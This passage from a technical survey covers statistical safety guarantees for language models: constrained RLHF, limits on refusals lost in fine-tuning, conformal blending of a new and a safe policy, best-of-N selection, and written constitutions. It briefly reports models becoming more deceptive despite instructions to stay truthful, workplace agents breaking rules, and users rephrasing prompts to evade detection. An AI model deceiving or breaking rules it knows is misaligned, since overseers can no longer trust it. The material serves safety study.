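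Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts may become more common after release and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. They leave such changes to future work and claim the guarantee only for a fixed distribution of prompts. A public chatbot will rarely meet that condition.

### Limiting the worst answers

Even if the cost model is perfect, many good answers can offset rare, severe failures in the average cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) therefore compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. The new model must be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost. This limit is weak if the reference model is itself harmful.

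Training a finished model on a new task can weaken its refusals, even if the new data are harmless. To limit this, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, take 5,000 prompts, each with a safe answer, and measure how much less likely the model has become to give that answer. They allow at most 5 per cent of the prompts to show a drop of more than 0.1 in the logarithm of that probability (a fall of about 10 per cent in the probability).

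A count of prompts changes in jumps, so it does not suit neural-network training, which relies on gradual adjustments. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a smoother quantity that is never smaller than the true share of prompts with a drop above 0.1. With their settings, this quantity is ten times the average drop, counting any prompt on which the model improved as zero. Keeping it at or below 0.05 limits the average drop to 0.005 and that share to 5 per cent. In practice, the method still limits an average, but improvements on some prompts cannot offset losses on others.

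At each training step, the method leaves the planned change alone if it respects the limit, and otherwise makes the smallest correction needed to respect it. Entesari and Fazlyab tested it on three models with between 4 and 9 billion parameters, with training data in which half the examples were harmful. They report that it consistently did better than existing defences. The limit applies to the 5,000 prompts in their data set, and no held-out test bounds the share of new prompts on which the model has become worse. Noise in the small training batches can also cause the model to exceed the limit, although a safety margin makes this less likely.

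Tightening the limit on average cost is sometimes enough to control the highest-cost episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) studied simulated navigation and movement tasks. On the two tasks where these episodes were worst, lowering the cost limit during training let methods with a Lagrange multiplier control them without a collapse in returns.

Researchers have also applied cost limits to robots that run on language models. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes SafeVLA, which uses a constrained decision problem to train models that turn images and instructions into movements. The survey notes that a limit on expected cost does not guarantee that any single run is safe.

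### Keeping a new model close to a safe one

A developer may have a model whose behaviour is acceptable and a newer one that performs better but may not be safe. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues combine the two models.

The blend starts from the new policy but caps how much more likely any action may be than under the safe policy:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\bigl(\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid x)\bigr)$$

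The symbol ∝ means that the method rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one cautious and one bold. The safe model gives the bold answer with probability 0.1 and the new model with probability 0.8. With β = 2, the cap lowers the bold answer from 0.8 to 0.2 and leaves the cautious answer at 0.2, so after rescaling each has a probability of 0.5. With β = 8 the blend matches the new model, and with β = 2/9 it matches the safe model.

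The system does not have to calculate these probabilities for every possible answer. It can draw an answer from the new model, divide the safe model's probability for that answer by the new model's, and multiply by β. It then accepts the answer with the resulting probability, or always if the result is above 1. If it rejects the answer, it draws another. With β = 2, it accepts a bold answer a quarter of the time and always accepts a cautious one.

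To choose β, the developer records how often the safe policy's actions broke the requirement. The algorithm then tries values of β in order, starting with the most cautious. It estimates the risk of each value by reweighting the records with importance sampling and adding a worst-case result for the next, unseen case. It stops at the first value whose estimated risk exceeds the user's limit α, and keeps the previous value. The developer can later choose another α without retraining either model.

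The guarantee requires a safe policy whose true risk is at most α. It then bounds the expected loss by

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\ B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one record were replaced by another. If α is 0.1, B is 1 and ε is 0.05, the bound is 0.145, so an unstable choice of β can weaken the guarantee considerably. The exact weights are also too slow to compute, and the practical version approximates them.

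This bound limits an average over the recorded data and the new cases, whereas a Seldonian guarantee limits how often the data lead to an unacceptable policy. Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose an algorithm for the courier returns a policy with 20 collisions per thousand trips for 10 per cent of data sets, and one with 1 per thousand for the rest. The average is 2.9, within a limit of 5, but the algorithm fails a Seldonian constraint with δ = 0.05. Suppose another algorithm returns a policy with 500 collisions per thousand trips for 4 per cent of data sets, and one with 4 per thousand for the rest. This one satisfies the Seldonian constraint, but its average is about 24.

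Prinster and colleagues tested a related method on medical questions, one that filters claims instead of blending two models. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered several thousand questions, GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had checked each claim against a reference answer. The filter removed claims to which the model assigned low confidence, to keep the average share of false claims among the rest below a limit. It met every limit tested, from 0.5 to 10 per cent, and kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, often far more.

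That result is useful for answers that mix true and false statements. But the measure gives a wrong dose the same weight as a wrong date, and a filter cannot add a warning that the model left out. The result also depends on which claims GPT-3.5-Turbo classified as false.

The researchers tested the blending method on a language model with 14 million parameters that proposed sequences of symbols, as a stand-in for designing molecules. Without the method, more than 80 per cent of the model's proposals eventually broke the rules for a valid sequence. With it, the researchers could set this rate, and moderate limits led to slightly better designs because the model wasted fewer attempts.

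### Choosing among several answers

Some methods leave the language model unchanged and control only which of its answers the user sees. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and the user sees the one that a scoring program rates highest. A larger N makes it more likely that the set includes a good answer, but also that it includes one the program overrates.

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "no-harm" rule for choosing N, the number of answers sampled per prompt. The rule uses past records of one answer per prompt and its true reward. For each N, it computes a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single answer, corrected for comparing many values of N on the same data. It picks the N with the highest bound, or stays with one answer if no bound is above zero. "Harm" here means a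 lower average reward, so the rule resembles the early work on policy improvement, where the only requirement was a minimum return. It does not protect against dangerous content unless the reward measures it.

The no-harm rule was tested on school mathematics problems, with a scorer choosing among N answers from a model. With a poor scorer and the model Qwen3.5-4B, a single answer was best, and always choosing from 256 answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Picking the N with the highest estimated reward reduced accuracy in 73 per cent of repetitions. The no-harm rule cut this to 14 per cent, still well above the intended 5 per cent. Its guarantee holds only for very large samples, and at N = 256 the estimate effectively rested on about 25 of the 3,973 recorded prompts. With a better scorer the rule never caused harm, but its caution limited the gains. For one model it raised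 accuracy by 20.6 points, compared with 23.7 for always using 256 answers.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) adds a separate harm limit to this kind of selection. The method ranks answers by reward minus λ times cost, using the λ that meets a limit on expected cost. This λ solves the constrained problem when the system ranks complete answers, but the method is only an approximation when it steers the model word by word. In experiments, best-of-N with this ranking did better than the other methods that leave the model unchanged, and came close to models with additional training. The limit again applies to the average score from a learned cost model.

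### Rules in words

Developers also state requirements in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses in training, mostly explains how its models should behave and why, but sets firm rules for some cases where the stakes are especially high. A written rule can forbid a harm that no annotator has labelled, and it applies to prompts unlike any in a test set. But it has no measure g or probability δ, so it gives no indication of how often a model will break it. El and Zou's models became more deceptive despite explicit instructions to stay truthful, and many of the workplace agents described earlier broke rules they could later identify.

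A developer can test whether a model complies with a written rule by having people check a sample of its answers. This works when the acceptable violation rate is moderate. For example, 598 answers without a violation would support a limit of 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For a rule against helping with mass murder, even one violation in a million answers might be too many, and supporting that limit with the same confidence would take about three million answers without a violation.
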